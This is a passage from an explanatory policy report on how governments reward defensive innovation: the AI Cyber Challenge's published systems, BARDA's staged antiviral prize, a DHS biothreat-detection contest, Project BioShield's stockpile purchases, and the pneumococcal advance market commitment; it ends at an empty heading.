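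The reply is weaker on timing. A repair protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can study a published patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. Maintainers had patched 36 of the 62 flaws that FuzzingBrain reported, and anyone else running the same published system on the same code might find the other 26. Reporting a flaw privately does not protect against someone who finds it independently. The case for publication is therefore strongest for software with active maintainers and automatic updates, and weakest for the old medical and industrial equipment that ARPA-H and DARPA had in mind.

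Withholding the systems would have hurt volunteer maintainers more than well-funded attackers, who can hire experts to build something similar. All seven systems also depended mainly on commercial AI models, whose suppliers can refuse suspicious requests or reserve their strongest versions for defenders. As those models get stronger, a system published in 2025 adds less to what attackers or defenders can already do.

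## Prizes paid in stages: the US antiviral and biodetection competitions

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge could score seven finished systems in six days, but a new drug needs years of laboratory and animal work before its first human trial. That is too long for most university groups and start-ups to wait for a prize. In 2026 two US agencies opened competitions that pay part of the prize money along the way. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds drugs, vaccines, tests and devices for use against biological and similar threats, is offering up to $150 million for work on new antiviral drugs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is offering just under $1 million for software that spots biological threats in genetic data.

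### One drug for many viruses

BARDA's SMART Antiviral Prize (Small Molecule Approaches for Rapid and Robust Treatment) seeks drugs that each work against many viruses in either Flaviviridae, the family that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile, or Togaviridae, the family that includes chikungunya. When the contest opened in February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved a broad-spectrum antiviral for any virus in either family, according to ASPR's *BARDA Launches $100 Million Prize Competition to Spur Innovation in Novel, Broad-spectrum Antivirals* (2026). ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the US health department that contains BARDA.

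Nobody knows which virus will cause the next outbreak, so a government that prepares a separate drug for each virus has to guess which ones to prepare for. A broad-spectrum drug that works across a virus family might also work against a member that scientists have not yet discovered. This is plausible because related viruses share parts. One winning team, at Washington University in St. Louis, is looking for a compound that blocks the enzyme alphaviruses, such as chikungunya and the equine encephalitis viruses, use to copy their genetic material. The enzyme varies little among alphaviruses, according to WashU's *Prize supports hunt for broad-spectrum antivirals* (2026), so one compound might disable it in many of them.

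BARDA has set demanding targets, according to the competition's draft list of desired features, which the grant-search service Granted AI reproduces. In cell tests, the drug should halve viral activity at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less for every virus on a fixed panel, and ideally at a tenth of that. It should work when started within 48 hours of the first symptoms, and ideally when started after five days.

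### Four stages before a human trial

The competition has four stages. Start2 Group (2025), which administers the prize, says the format should attract new innovators and lower barriers for researchers new to the field.

| Stage | What a team must supply | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A convincing plan, without extensive data | Nine of $2.5 million |
| Hit-to-lead | At least one series of related compounds that reliably stops the viruses in cells, with early safety data | Up to seven of $7.5 million |
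| Lead optimisation | An improved compound that works in infected animals | Amounts still to come |
| Preparation for human trials | The safety and manufacturing data that the FDA requires before a first trial in people | Amounts still to come |

In the concept stage, judges were to rank the written proposals, question about 15 applicants by video and recommend eight winners. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) reported in August that BARDA had chosen nine, six working on Flaviviridae and three on Togaviridae. BARDA also added $50 million to the original $100 million. The concept awards total $22.5 million and the next stage's awards will total at most $52.5 million, which leaves up to $75 million for the last two stages.

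Under the draft terms for the hit-to-lead stage, which Granted AI reproduces and BARDA may still change, teams can submit data from early 2027. The organisers will review submissions in the order they arrive and pay the first teams whose data meet a demanding "Optimal" standard. Teams that meet only the lower "Essential" standard can be paid only at the end, from any money left. Teams that skipped the concept stage can enter too, but BARDA reserves three of the seven awards for concept winners. If new entrants win the other four, six of the nine concept winners will get nothing at this stage.

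The competition has not yet produced a drug. In October 2026 the Washington University team was still searching for candidate compounds. Even success in all four stages would produce only a compound ready for its first human trial, with years of trials to follow before any approval.

### How staged payment changes who can enter

A hypothetical team must complete three rounds of work costing $4 million, $10 million and $16 million, with an even chance of failing each one. It stops if it fails a round, so it spends $13 million on average, and it has a one-in-eight chance of finishing. If the government offers a single prize at the end, it must be at least $104 million for the team to break even on average, and the team must fund $30 million of work before it receives anything.

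Suppose the government instead pays $8 million, $20 million and $32 million for success in rounds one, two and three. The team still breaks even on average, and the government still expects to pay $13 million. But the team can put each payment towards the next round, so it never needs more than $6 million of its own. These figures are invented and ignore interest and rival teams, but they show why a small team might enter a staged contest and stay out of one with a single large prize.

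In return, the government accepts more risk. In this example, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that it pays for one or two successful rounds and never gets a finished candidate. BARDA's concept stage goes further, because it pays $2.5 million for a plan and the winners then spend the money on laboratory work. This is push funding, much like a research grant. The later stages are closer to a true prize because BARDA pays for results.

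Ordinary contracts can also pay in stages. In August 2026 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases awarded Arisan Therapeutics (2026) $3 million to develop an Ebola drug, with up to $24 million available in total. Any money after the first 11 months depends on the company reaching set milestones and on the institute choosing to continue. The institute picked one company and one compound and can judge progress as it goes, while BARDA is running a competition and will pay whichever teams reach the standard first, including some it turned down or had never heard of. But a team can meet the standard and still go unpaid because others were faster.

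The race may also reward companies for work they would have done without it. Atea, a company that advertised for partners on the competition's website, already has a compound that it says is potent in laboratory tests against dengue, Zika, West Nile, chikungunya and several other viruses. If such a company won $7.5 million mainly for data it already had, the prize would have sped up little at that stage, although the money might still pay for the next one. BARDA reduces this problem by reserving awards for concept winners, and could reduce it further by asking entrants which results they had before the contest opened.

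Staged payment has not yet brought in many small companies. Seven of the nine concept winners are universities, hospitals or research institutes, including Stanford, Rockefeller and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The other two are Neomorph, a biotechnology company, and Shionogi, part of a large Japanese drug maker. A laboratory at a famous university may have no money for drug development, so the prize could matter a great deal. But these winners know how to apply for grants, so a contest that begins with a written proposal suits them.

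### A small prize for detecting biological threats

The DHS competition, Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat, has a narrower task. Environmental monitors can collect air or water and sequence all the genetic material in it, which produces a huge mixture of mostly harmless sequences known as metagenomic data. Software usually looks for dangerous organisms by comparing the sequences with a library of known ones, so it may miss a computer-designed pathogen that resembles nothing in the library. DHS wants programs that can find known, novel and unknown threats in such data. The programs must also explain each result and give a confidence level for it, according to ExecutiveGov.

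The contest opened in September 2026 and has three stages: a proposal, a prototype and a blinded test. In November DHS named eight finalists (five companies and three university teams), which each receive up to $10,000, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million "Ready, Set… ID the Biothreat" Challenge* (2026). Up to three of them will receive up to $75,000 each and go on to the final, which offers $450,000 to the winner, $150,000 to the runner-up and up to $74,990 for honourable mentions. These sums total $979,990, $20,000 less than the official total of $999,990. The difference equals two more first-stage awards, so DHS may have planned for ten finalists.

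The $10,000 that DHS pays for a proposal covers perhaps a few weeks of one programmer's time, so DHS is relying on entrants who already have most of what they need, which is reasonable for software. Another 2026 contest, in which DARPA asked entrants to trace the origin of biological threats from large datasets, went from launch to final prizes in about four months (DARPA, *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale*, 2026).

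Entrants in the DHS contest keep the intellectual property they bring to it, whereas finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had to publish their systems. Keeping detection software private could improve security, because an attacker with a copy could keep altering a pathogen's sequence until the program failed to flag it. But cities and foreign governments may then have to buy the winning program or do without it.

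### What each contest can verify

In a blinded test, the organisers know which samples contain a threat and the entrants do not, so a team cannot tune its program to the answers or win with a good presentation. DHS's previous contest of this kind, the Hidden Signals Challenge, had no such test. It offered $300,000 in 2017 and 2018, and gave its $150,000 grand prize to Boston Children's Hospital for a proposed dashboard that combined Twitter posts and Google searches with disease reports. The department's science directorate praised the strength of the top entries' system designs (DHS S&T, 2018), but a strong design does not guarantee that the finished system will detect an outbreak.

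A blinded test still leaves two gaps. The organisers have to create the "unknown" threats themselves, so they can include threats that the entrants have never seen, but not ones that nobody has thought of. The test also provides little evidence about rare false alarms. Suppose a program examines 300 harmless samples and raises no false alarm. By a standard statistical rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. A city that analysed 100 samples a day with such a program might get a false alarm every day, and its health officials would soon learn to ignore them. DHS could narrow this second gap by running the finalists' programs for several months on data from monitors already in use.

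At the hit-to-lead stage of the antiviral contest, BARDA can check for itself that a compound stops certain viruses in cells, because its contest administrator has advertised for laboratories that can test compounds against live dengue and chikungunya viruses. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, planned a similar check in an earlier contest for diagnostic tests, in which two independent laboratories would evaluate the prototypes before the winners shared up to $20 million.

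The antiviral contest ends before human trials begin, so its results can't show that a drug works in people. A compound that stops a virus in a dish may never reach the infected tissue, or may damage the liver at the dose a patient would need. Animal studies catch some of these failures but not all. The concept stage provides even less evidence, because the judges could only choose the plans they found most convincing.

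Fixed standards also give developers a strong incentive to submit a compound as soon as it meets the Optimal standard, even if two more months of work would make it safer or more potent. BARDA can correct some of this in the lead optimisation stage, but only for compounds that reach it.

### Evidence on prizes in general

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 814 US federal prize competitions between 2010 and 2020. They awarded roughly $243 million in total, or about $300,000 per competition. Federal spending on research and development came to $1.3 trillion over the same period, so the government awarded about 2 cents in prizes for every $100 of research spending. The DHS contest is larger than average but still of a familiar kind. The antiviral prize is very unusual. Its $150 million is more than 60 per cent of what all 814 competitions awarded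 together, so experience with small contests may be a poor guide to it.

CSET recommends prizes for specific, measurable problems, in addition to ordinary research funding. It cites, for example, a 2020 contest for software that finds unfavourable terms in licence agreements, which gave the government three usable products for $20,000 in prizes. CSET's later review, *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, counted 607 federal prizes from 2020 to 2025, including 178 in health and life science. It describes a research group that had not thought of applying its technology to opioid problems until it saw a contest, and then built a research programme on the subject. BARDA hopes for the same effect when it invites newcomers.

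But the number of prizes does not measure how much they sped up innovation. CSET also says that contests rarely fail, partly because even a contest without a winner sets a benchmark for the field, but almost any contest would meet that standard.

Better evidence comes from *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, 2012), which studied the farm machinery prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its annual competitions from 1839 to 1939. The prizes greatly increased the number of entries, and the quality of patents in the same fields rose too. The effect on patents was especially clear in periods when the society chose prize categories by a strict rotation, regardless of what inventors were doing. This makes it less likely that the society was simply choosing fields in which inventors were already busy. The study also found that the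 increase was not just existing inventive work moving from one field to another, and that medals mattered more than money.

These results apply best to defensive technology that, like a Victorian plough or steam engine, judges can test and customers are ready to buy. Security software often meets both conditions. A medal probably helped a machine maker sell to farmers, and a good result in a government's blinded test could help a small company sell detection software to cities and airports. An emergency antiviral has no customers ready to buy it, and a medal will not fund clinical trials. Prestige might help a university team find investors, but those investors will want to know who would buy the drug.

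### A prize without a buyer

The main objection to the antiviral prize is that it ends before anyone has agreed to buy the product. A team that wins every stage will have a promising compound and a file for the FDA. It must then pay for human trials, which can cost far more than its prize money, and the drug's largest sales may come only in an outbreak. Investors expect this, which may reduce the private money that teams can raise even in the early stages. Dengue and chikungunya provide some regular demand because they infect millions of people each year, but many of the patients live in countries that cannot pay high prices.

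In BARDA's public case for the prize, Start2 Group says that preparedness requires several candidate drugs and that the contest will strengthen their supply. The later stages also require contestants to have contact with the FDA and work on manufacturing, which should make a winning compound less risky for investors. However, BARDA's announcements of the prize include no promise to buy the winning drugs.

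BARDA makes larger commitments elsewhere, including purchases for a national stockpile. In October 2026 it awarded IAVI (2026), a non-profit research organisation, $36 million of a contract worth up to $99 million for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola disease. The contract covers a first human trial and includes options for larger-scale manufacturing, and one of IAVI's partners would fill vials for a stockpile. BARDA could offer a successful antiviral team something similar, but the Bundibugyo contract came during an epidemic with more than 10,000 confirmed cases, and a developer cannot count on an offer that may come only after an outbreak begins. The developer also cannot be sure that official priorities will last. Before launching the prize, the health department had ended BARDA-funded mRNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS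 launches $100M antiviral prize to develop broad-spectrum therapies*.

Some agencies connect a prize to a purchase from the start. In what CSET calls challenge-based acquisition, the contest also satisfies the rules for competitive procurement, so the agency can buy from the winner more quickly. Purchases can also follow without such a plan. After the program Mayhem won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, its developers received an $8 million contract to bring it to production and a $45 million contract to deploy it across US military networks. These contracts were possible because the software was nearly ready to use. Since a compound that has never been given to a patient is not close to ready, BARDA would have to make a conditional promise, for example to buy a stated number of treatments at a stated price if the FDA approves the drug.

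DHS is closer to being a customer for the winner of its own contest. According to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), its officials plan "large investments" in biological monitoring and are considering sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. The department already tests about 16 detection technologies at a time in boxes in the New York subway. The winning program could run on data from sites like these soon after the final. DHS would then get the long trial that a blinded test cannot provide, and the developer would get some evidence that a buyer exists.

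## Guaranteed purchases for a stockpile: Project BioShield

The winners of BARDA's antiviral prize will have to find their own buyers. Project BioShield, a US programme that began in 2004, lets the health department agree to buy a drug or vaccine up to ten years before it expects delivery. Once delivered, the doses go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medicines.

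Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The government wanted products to counter chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, but few existed. Drug companies blamed the lack of a commercial market, according to *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Anthrax is rare and smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so hospitals have little reason to buy products against either. The US government is almost the only customer, and before the programme began, a company could not know whether the government would buy its product or at what price.

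### Payment on delivery

Congress set aside $5.593 billion at once for purchases over ten years. Before any of it could be spent, the Department of Homeland Security had to determine that a particular agent, such as anthrax, posed a material threat to the country. The health and homeland security secretaries then recommended a purchase, and the president had to approve it. After that, the health department signed an advance purchase agreement, a contract that fixed the number of doses and the price.

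The department could also stockpile a product before the FDA approved it, if the evidence suggested it would qualify for approval within eight years (Congress later extended this to ten). The same Act let the government authorise unapproved products in an emergency.

In the original design, the department paid the company only when it delivered a product that met the requirements. If the company failed, the department could end the contract and pay nothing. *Project Bioshield* (2007), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, points out that this removed the risk that nobody would buy a finished product, but the company still bore the whole loss if the product never worked.

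### The VaxGen contract

In November 2004, the department awarded the first BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small US biotechnology company. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose, with the first 25 million due within two years. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then yearly boosters. The government hoped that the new vaccine, made from a purified anthrax protein, would need no more than three doses.

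The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had been paying VaxGen and a British company, Avecia, to develop versions of this vaccine since 2002. It chose two companies because vaccines often fail, and it reimbursed their expenses because nobody could predict the cost of development. When VaxGen won the purchase contract, it was at least a year from finishing its mid-stage human trials and still had to complete stability tests from its first NIAID contract. NIAID officials told GAO that they had thought it was too early to buy the vaccine.

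Health department officials felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. One of them put the chance of success at 80 to 90 per cent, while VaxGen put it at 10 to 15 per cent. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at this stage typically has a 30 per cent chance of success and needs another five to eight years.

The strength of the contract as an incentive depended on these odds. At 80 to 90 per cent, an $877.5 million contract is worth about $700 million to $790 million on average, before costs. At 10 to 15 per cent, it is worth only $88 million to $132 million. The FDA put the cost of developing a vaccine at $500 million to $1.2 billion, so even with NIAID's help with those costs, the contract was a poor bet by VaxGen's own estimate. Its officials told GAO that they were counting on the department to be flexible about the deadlines.

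The vaccine's main technical problem was stability. A stockpiled vaccine must stay safe and potent in storage for years, and VaxGen could not show that its product was stable enough even for the next trial. The company never had more than 120 staff, and its chief scientific officer left during the mid-stage trials. NIAID convened a panel of experts to help. NIAID says it then offered to pay for experts and VaxGen declined, while VaxGen says NIAID refused to fund the work the panel recommended.

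The requirements also changed. In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on using unapproved products in an emergency. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield vaccine would need to be about 30 per cent of the way to a licence, but it read the guidance as requiring 85 to 90 per cent. VaxGen had to fund the extra tests itself. Meanwhile, the department bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. The FDA then told VaxGen that in an emergency the government would use the company's vaccine only after BioThrax had run out.

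In May 2006 the department gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. In November the FDA blocked the next trial because of the stability problem, so VaxGen missed the deadline for starting it. The department cancelled the contract on 19 December, as CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported.

VaxGen kept about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements that the department required. Payment on delivery therefore protected the BioShield budget almost completely, although NIAID had separately spent money on development. But the country still had no new vaccine, and the FDA did not approve an anthrax vaccine needing only two doses until July 2023. That vaccine, Cyfendus, comes from Emergent BioSolutions, which also makes BioThrax.

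The contract also attracted small firms instead of the large drug makers the government had hoped to involve, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. A large company could have assigned a whole department to the stability problem, but it had more profitable uses for those people. A small company with few other prospects had more reason to accept a high risk of failure, and was less able to cope when something went wrong. GAO's experts thought the timetable nearly impossible for any company, so a larger supplier might have failed too.

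### Push funding and milestone payments

On the day the department cancelled VaxGen's contract, President George W. Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created BARDA. By then it was clear that a guaranteed purchase was not enough. BARDA later wrote that too few products had been developed far enough for BioShield to buy.

BARDA can provide push funding, which pays directly for the later stages of development, after the early research that the National Institutes of Health supports and before a product is ready for a BioShield contract. The Act also allowed BioShield contracts to pay up to half their value at agreed milestones, before the company delivers anything.

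Under these rules, VaxGen could have received as much as $439 million before delivery, which might have bought the expertise to solve the stability problem. But if the vaccine had still failed, the government could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of $2 million. Milestone payments limit such a loss only if officials tie them to real tests of the product.

Congress paid for much of this by taking money from the purchase fund. By 2013 it had moved $1.825 billion to BARDA, $304 million to basic research and $137 million to influenza preparedness, and cancelled another $25 million. That left about $3.3 billion of the original $5.6 billion for purchases. A company that started work in 2004 because of the promised fund would have seen Congress remove about two-fifths of it.

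The transfers were probably still a good use of the money. The department was committing an average of $330 million a year to purchases, well below the planned $560 million, and the unspent money was not helping products stalled in development. But a more credible arrangement would have given BARDA its own budget from the start and left the purchase fund intact. Congress began funding BARDA's development work directly in 2014.

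### What BioShield bought

By spring 2014 the department had committed $3.309 billion under contracts for 12 products. The table shows the six largest purchases, using the Congressional Research Service's figures. The costs per dose are approximate because some totals include replacements for expired stock.

| Product | Doses | Cost | Cost per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioThrax anthrax vaccine | 28.75 million | $700 million | $24 |
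| MVA smallpox vaccine | 24 million | $652 million | $27 |
| Raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment | 125,000 | $530 million | $4,240 |
| Botulism antitoxin | 200,000 | $476 million | $2,380 |
| Arestvyr, a smallpox antiviral | 1.7 million | $433 million | $255 |
| Anthrax immune globulin, an antibody treatment | 20,000 | $224 million | $11,200 |

BioThrax cost about twice as much per dose as VaxGen had agreed to charge, though VaxGen never showed that it could supply vaccine at that price. About 90 per cent of BioShield's money went on countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox and botulism. It had bought nothing against eight of the other threats on the official list, including plague and Ebola.

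Later purchases widened the range to include a rapid Ebola test and several treatments for severe burns (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2021). By its twentieth anniversary the programme had spent more than $12 billion and supported 39 products, according to ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024). Three of these already had FDA approval when the government bought them. Another 22 had since gained approval, two were available under different rules and six were in late-stage development. ASPR does not say what happened to the remaining six.

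The $12 billion works out to about $550 million for each of those 22 approvals, which is near the bottom of the FDA's cost range for developing a single vaccine. The money also bought millions of doses. The full cost was higher because BARDA and the National Institutes of Health spent separately on many of the same products.

Most of the success came late. After 15 years, BARDA counted 27 projects, 15 products in the stockpile and ten with FDA approval. ASPR's current web page, *Project Bioshield*, lists 29 projects, 23 products in the stockpile and 25 with approval. The two counts may not use the same definitions, and 29 projects is hard to reconcile with 39 products unless some projects cover more than one. Still, the rise in approvals suggests that critics who judged the programme by VaxGen in 2006 did so too early.

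The FDA also often accepts evidence from animals that these products work, because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax or nerve agents. Some products have since helped patients in real emergencies. Health workers used the smallpox vaccine and two smallpox antivirals during the mpox outbreak, and the first FDA-approved Ebola vaccine and treatment in several outbreaks in Africa. They have also treated natural cases of botulism with the antitoxin, but no mass attack has tested the stockpile as a whole.

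BARDA claims that the programme created products that would not otherwise exist. This is plausible for a botulism antitoxin with hardly any private customers. It is much less plausible for Neupogen and Leukine, which were already approved for other uses before BioShield bought them to treat radiation sickness. For those two drugs, the government secured a supply and paid for some further development.

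### Replacing what expires

The government also has to keep replacing stockpiled doses as they expire. In 2007 GAO found that BioThrax worth more than $12 million had already expired, and that 28 lots costing about $123 million would expire in 2008. It warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year. It proposed a single inventory shared with the Department of Defense, which vaccinated large numbers of troops and could use the oldest doses first. Both departments broadly agreed, but raised problems with transferring funds and with the legal protection they gave the manufacturer.

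For products with ordinary customers, the government can pay the manufacturer to hold a reserve and keep replacing it with fresh stock. BioShield did this with Neupogen and Leukine, which hospitals use regularly. This arrangement works less well for the products that most need BioShield, because they have almost no other buyers.

Each new product therefore adds to the cost of maintaining the stockpile. In its multiyear budget, ASPR (2026) plans to move up to 13 more products into the stockpile by the 2029 financial year, but says that the stockpile's funding has not kept pace with its requirements. If the government cannot afford to replace a product, the manufacturer may lose its only significant customer after completing its contract.

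### Dependence on a few suppliers

The stockpile depends heavily on Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company. In May 2026 the government ordered about $64.5 million of botulism antitoxin from it under an existing ten-year contract (Emergent BioSolutions, 2026). In September the company announced that BARDA had ordered about $24 million of Cyfendus (Emergent BioSolutions, 2026). Earlier in the year the Department of War had ordered up to $21.5 million of BioThrax. The three orders total up to $110 million.

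The government now buys its anthrax vaccines, BioThrax and Cyfendus, and its botulism antitoxin from Emergent. It would have trouble replacing the company quickly if Emergent raised its prices or had to close a factory. The two vaccines also have the same active ingredient, so a fault in making it could interrupt supplies of both. In 2014 a different company, Cangene, supplied the botulism antitoxin and the anthrax immune globulin. Emergent and Cangene products together accounted for $1.4 billion of the first $3.3 billion in BioShield purchases.

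Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that the market is too small for more companies. ASPR gives this argument some support, observing that manufacturers of these products can currently meet only US government requirements and that purchases by other countries could expand their capacity. Suppose, for example, that keeping a vaccine plant open costs $60 million a year and the government orders $100 million of vaccine a year. A single plant would easily cover its costs. Two plants splitting the orders would each bring in $50 million and lose $10 million, so the government would have to pay at least another $20 million a year to keep both open.

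For a vaccine that millions of people would need at once, the extra $20 million may still be worth paying as insurance. The government can also reduce its dependence on a single supplier by buying different kinds of protection against the same threat. For smallpox, it has bought a vaccine from Bavarian Nordic and an antiviral from SIGA Technologies, so a manufacturing problem at one company would not leave it with nothing. The cheapest time to keep companies competing is during development, as NIAID did with VaxGen and Avecia, but the losing company may then leave the field.

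A dominant supplier also has a strong interest in how much the government buys. Emergent BioSolutions (2023) complained in a position paper that the government had chronically underfunded the stockpile and let much of its smallpox vaccine expire without a plan to replace it. Emergent sells smallpox products, so it would profit from a larger budget. ASPR has also complained of underfunding, though it too would benefit from more money.

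### A promise that depends on yearly budgets

When the original ten-year fund ended in 2013, Congress began funding BioShield one year at a time. Its 2013 renewal of the preparedness law authorised up to $2.8 billion over five years, an average of $560 million a year. But an authorisation only permits spending. Congress must appropriate the money separately, and for 2014 it appropriated just $255 million. It later authorised $7.1 billion over ten years from 2019, but never set that sum aside in advance.

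Developers told Congress that an advance fund helps them win support inside their companies and raise money from investors. The Congressional Research Service replies that the Department of Defense and NASA manage long, complicated purchases with yearly budgets. It also warns that a longer advance fund gives Congress more chances to divert the money, as happened after 2004. The comparison with defence does little to reassure a small company whose only product is an emergency vaccine, since the company may not survive a year without an order.

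Yearly budgets are less of a problem for a company once it has a signed contract and the department has committed the money. They matter most to a company deciding whether to begin work, because it has to guess how much Congress will provide in five or ten years. They also matter to existing suppliers, whose replacement orders depend on future budgets.

Funding has grown since 2014 but is still unpredictable. BioShield received $825 million in 2025 and $850 million in 2026, and the president requested $725 million for 2027, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The request would cut BARDA's separate development budget from $1.05 billion to $654 million. Part of that cut may be money moved between budget lines, since the request also adds $317 million for pandemic preparedness and biodefense.

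Government planners estimate that BARDA, including BioShield and pandemic influenza work, needs $13.7 billion for 2027 (ASPR, 2026). The president's request for those three areas is about $1.7 billion, roughly an eighth of that. Agencies tend to estimate their needs generously, so a company that plans around the published estimate instead of the actual budget could build a factory for orders it never receives.

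### The lapsed law and the 2026 bill

The law that created BARDA needs periodic renewal, and many of its provisions expired in September 2023. The practical effect was limited. Most of the expired provisions authorised spending, and Congress continued to fund several of the programmes without them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Congress also temporarily extended some other powers, several of them until 30 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2025). BioShield's own ten-year authorisation dates from 2019, so it was not due to end in 2023.

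The lapse still makes the government a less reliable customer. A supplier can reasonably wonder whether Congress will support purchases in 2035 if it cannot renew the basic law on time. House and Senate committees advanced renewal bills in 2023, but they disagreed about whether the law should also address ordinary drug shortages, and Congress did not pass a full renewal.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked for views on a new version, and health groups sent comments in February 2026. The two representatives introduced the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act in the House on 24 November. Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) says that the 2023 lapse created uncertainty for private partners and for the supply of medical countermeasures. The bill's introduction is the latest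 known step, and both chambers would still have to pass it before the president could sign it. Renewal would restore the legal basis for the lapsed programmes, but companies would still learn how much BioShield could spend only from each year's appropriation.

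## Promising to buy a vaccine before it exists: the pneumococcal commitment and Operation Warp Speed

BioShield's first contract went to one small company, VaxGen, which would be paid only if it delivered. Two later vaccine programmes used different terms. In 2009 a group of donors made an open offer to any company that could supply poor countries with a suitable vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2020 the US government signed contracts with several developers of Covid vaccines at once, and paid some of them for development as well as for doses.

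### The arithmetic of push and pull

A firm has reason to invest if the chance of success (p), multiplied by the net reward (R), exceeds the cost of development (C):

p × R > C

The net reward is the firm's sales revenue minus production costs. If development costs $400 million and has a 20 per cent chance of success, the net reward must exceed $2 billion for the firm to expect a profit, because 20 per cent of $2 billion is $400 million.

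If a government grant covers half the cost, the firm risks only $200 million of its own money, so a reward of just over $1 billion is enough. The table compares the two arrangements at the firm's break-even point, assuming the government also pays the whole reward.

| | Promised reward only | Grant for half the cost, plus a promised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed | $2 billion | $1 billion |
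| Firm's loss if the product fails | $400 million | $200 million |
| Government's loss if the product fails | Nothing | $200 million |
| Government's average spending | $400 million | $400 million |

The government spends the same on average in both cases. With the promise alone, it pays $2 billion one time in five. With the grant, it always pays $200 million and pays another $1 billion one time in five. The grant moves half of the loss from failure onto taxpayers and halves the money the firm needs to raise.

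The averages stop being equal when the reward is years away. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and the reward comes eight years after the spending, the $2 billion reward has to rise to about $4.3 billion. A government that can borrow at 4 per cent would then pay about $627 million on average, in today's money, for the promise alone, and about $513 million for the mixture. Push funding is cheaper here because the government can borrow at a lower rate than the return the firm's investors want.

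Pull funding makes use of a firm's knowledge of its own chances, which is usually better than the government's. Suppose the firm puts its chances at 5 per cent. The $2 billion promise is worth only $100 million to it, so it stays out and the government pays nothing. A grant for the full cost would attract the firm, and the government would probably pay for a failure. The half grant would still keep the firm out, since it would have to spend $200 million for a $1 billion reward that is worth $50 million to it. A mixed scheme therefore keeps some of the protection against funding likely failures, provided the firm pays a serious share of the cost.

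The firm must also believe the promise. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the government will pay, the reward has to double to $4 billion. A binding contract can save the government a lot of money by removing that doubt.

### The offer to vaccine makers

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) traces the idea to a 2004 proposal by Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Donors would add to the price of a new vaccine, and in return the manufacturer would keep its own price close to the cost of making another dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the pneumococcal scheme, so they know it well but were also assessing their own work.

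In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it cost too much for these countries and targeted the strains common in rich ones. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help change this, with three-quarters coming from Italy and the UK. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, ran the scheme from 2009.

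Manufacturers received $7 for each of the early doses. Gavi, with a contribution from the country receiving the vaccine, paid the ordinary price of up to $3.50, and the donors' fund paid the rest. Once a manufacturer had received its full share of the fund, it had to keep supplying the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose until its contract ended.

Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. The target was 200 million doses a year, and each contract lasted ten years. Gavi's *How it works* gives the example of a firm that promises 50 million doses a year. That is a quarter of the target, so the firm can receive a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The money pays for a supplement of $3.50 on about 107 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 500 million the firm must supply over ten years. If it charges the full $3.50 for the rest, its average price is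 $4.25 a dose.

Tying the money to the amount supplied gives companies a reason to build larger factories. Suppose the donors had instead added $3.50 to every dose until the $1.5 billion ran out, and only one company had a vaccine. With a factory making 20 million doses a year, the company would collect the whole fund in about 21 years. With a factory five times as large, it would collect the same amount in about four years, but getting the money sooner may not justify building the larger factory. Under the actual rules, a company that promised only 20 million doses a year could never receive more than $150 million.

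The scheme guaranteed the price much more firmly than the number of doses. According to Gavi, the standard contracts committed its side to buying 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the doses in the first three years, so manufacturers still had to worry about demand. Pfizer cut its long-term price to $3.40 in 2013 and $3.30 from 2014, and in return Gavi guaranteed payment for 80 per cent of the doses due between 2013 and 2015. Pfizer evidently accepted less revenue per dose in exchange for more certainty about sales.

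### What the commitment achieved

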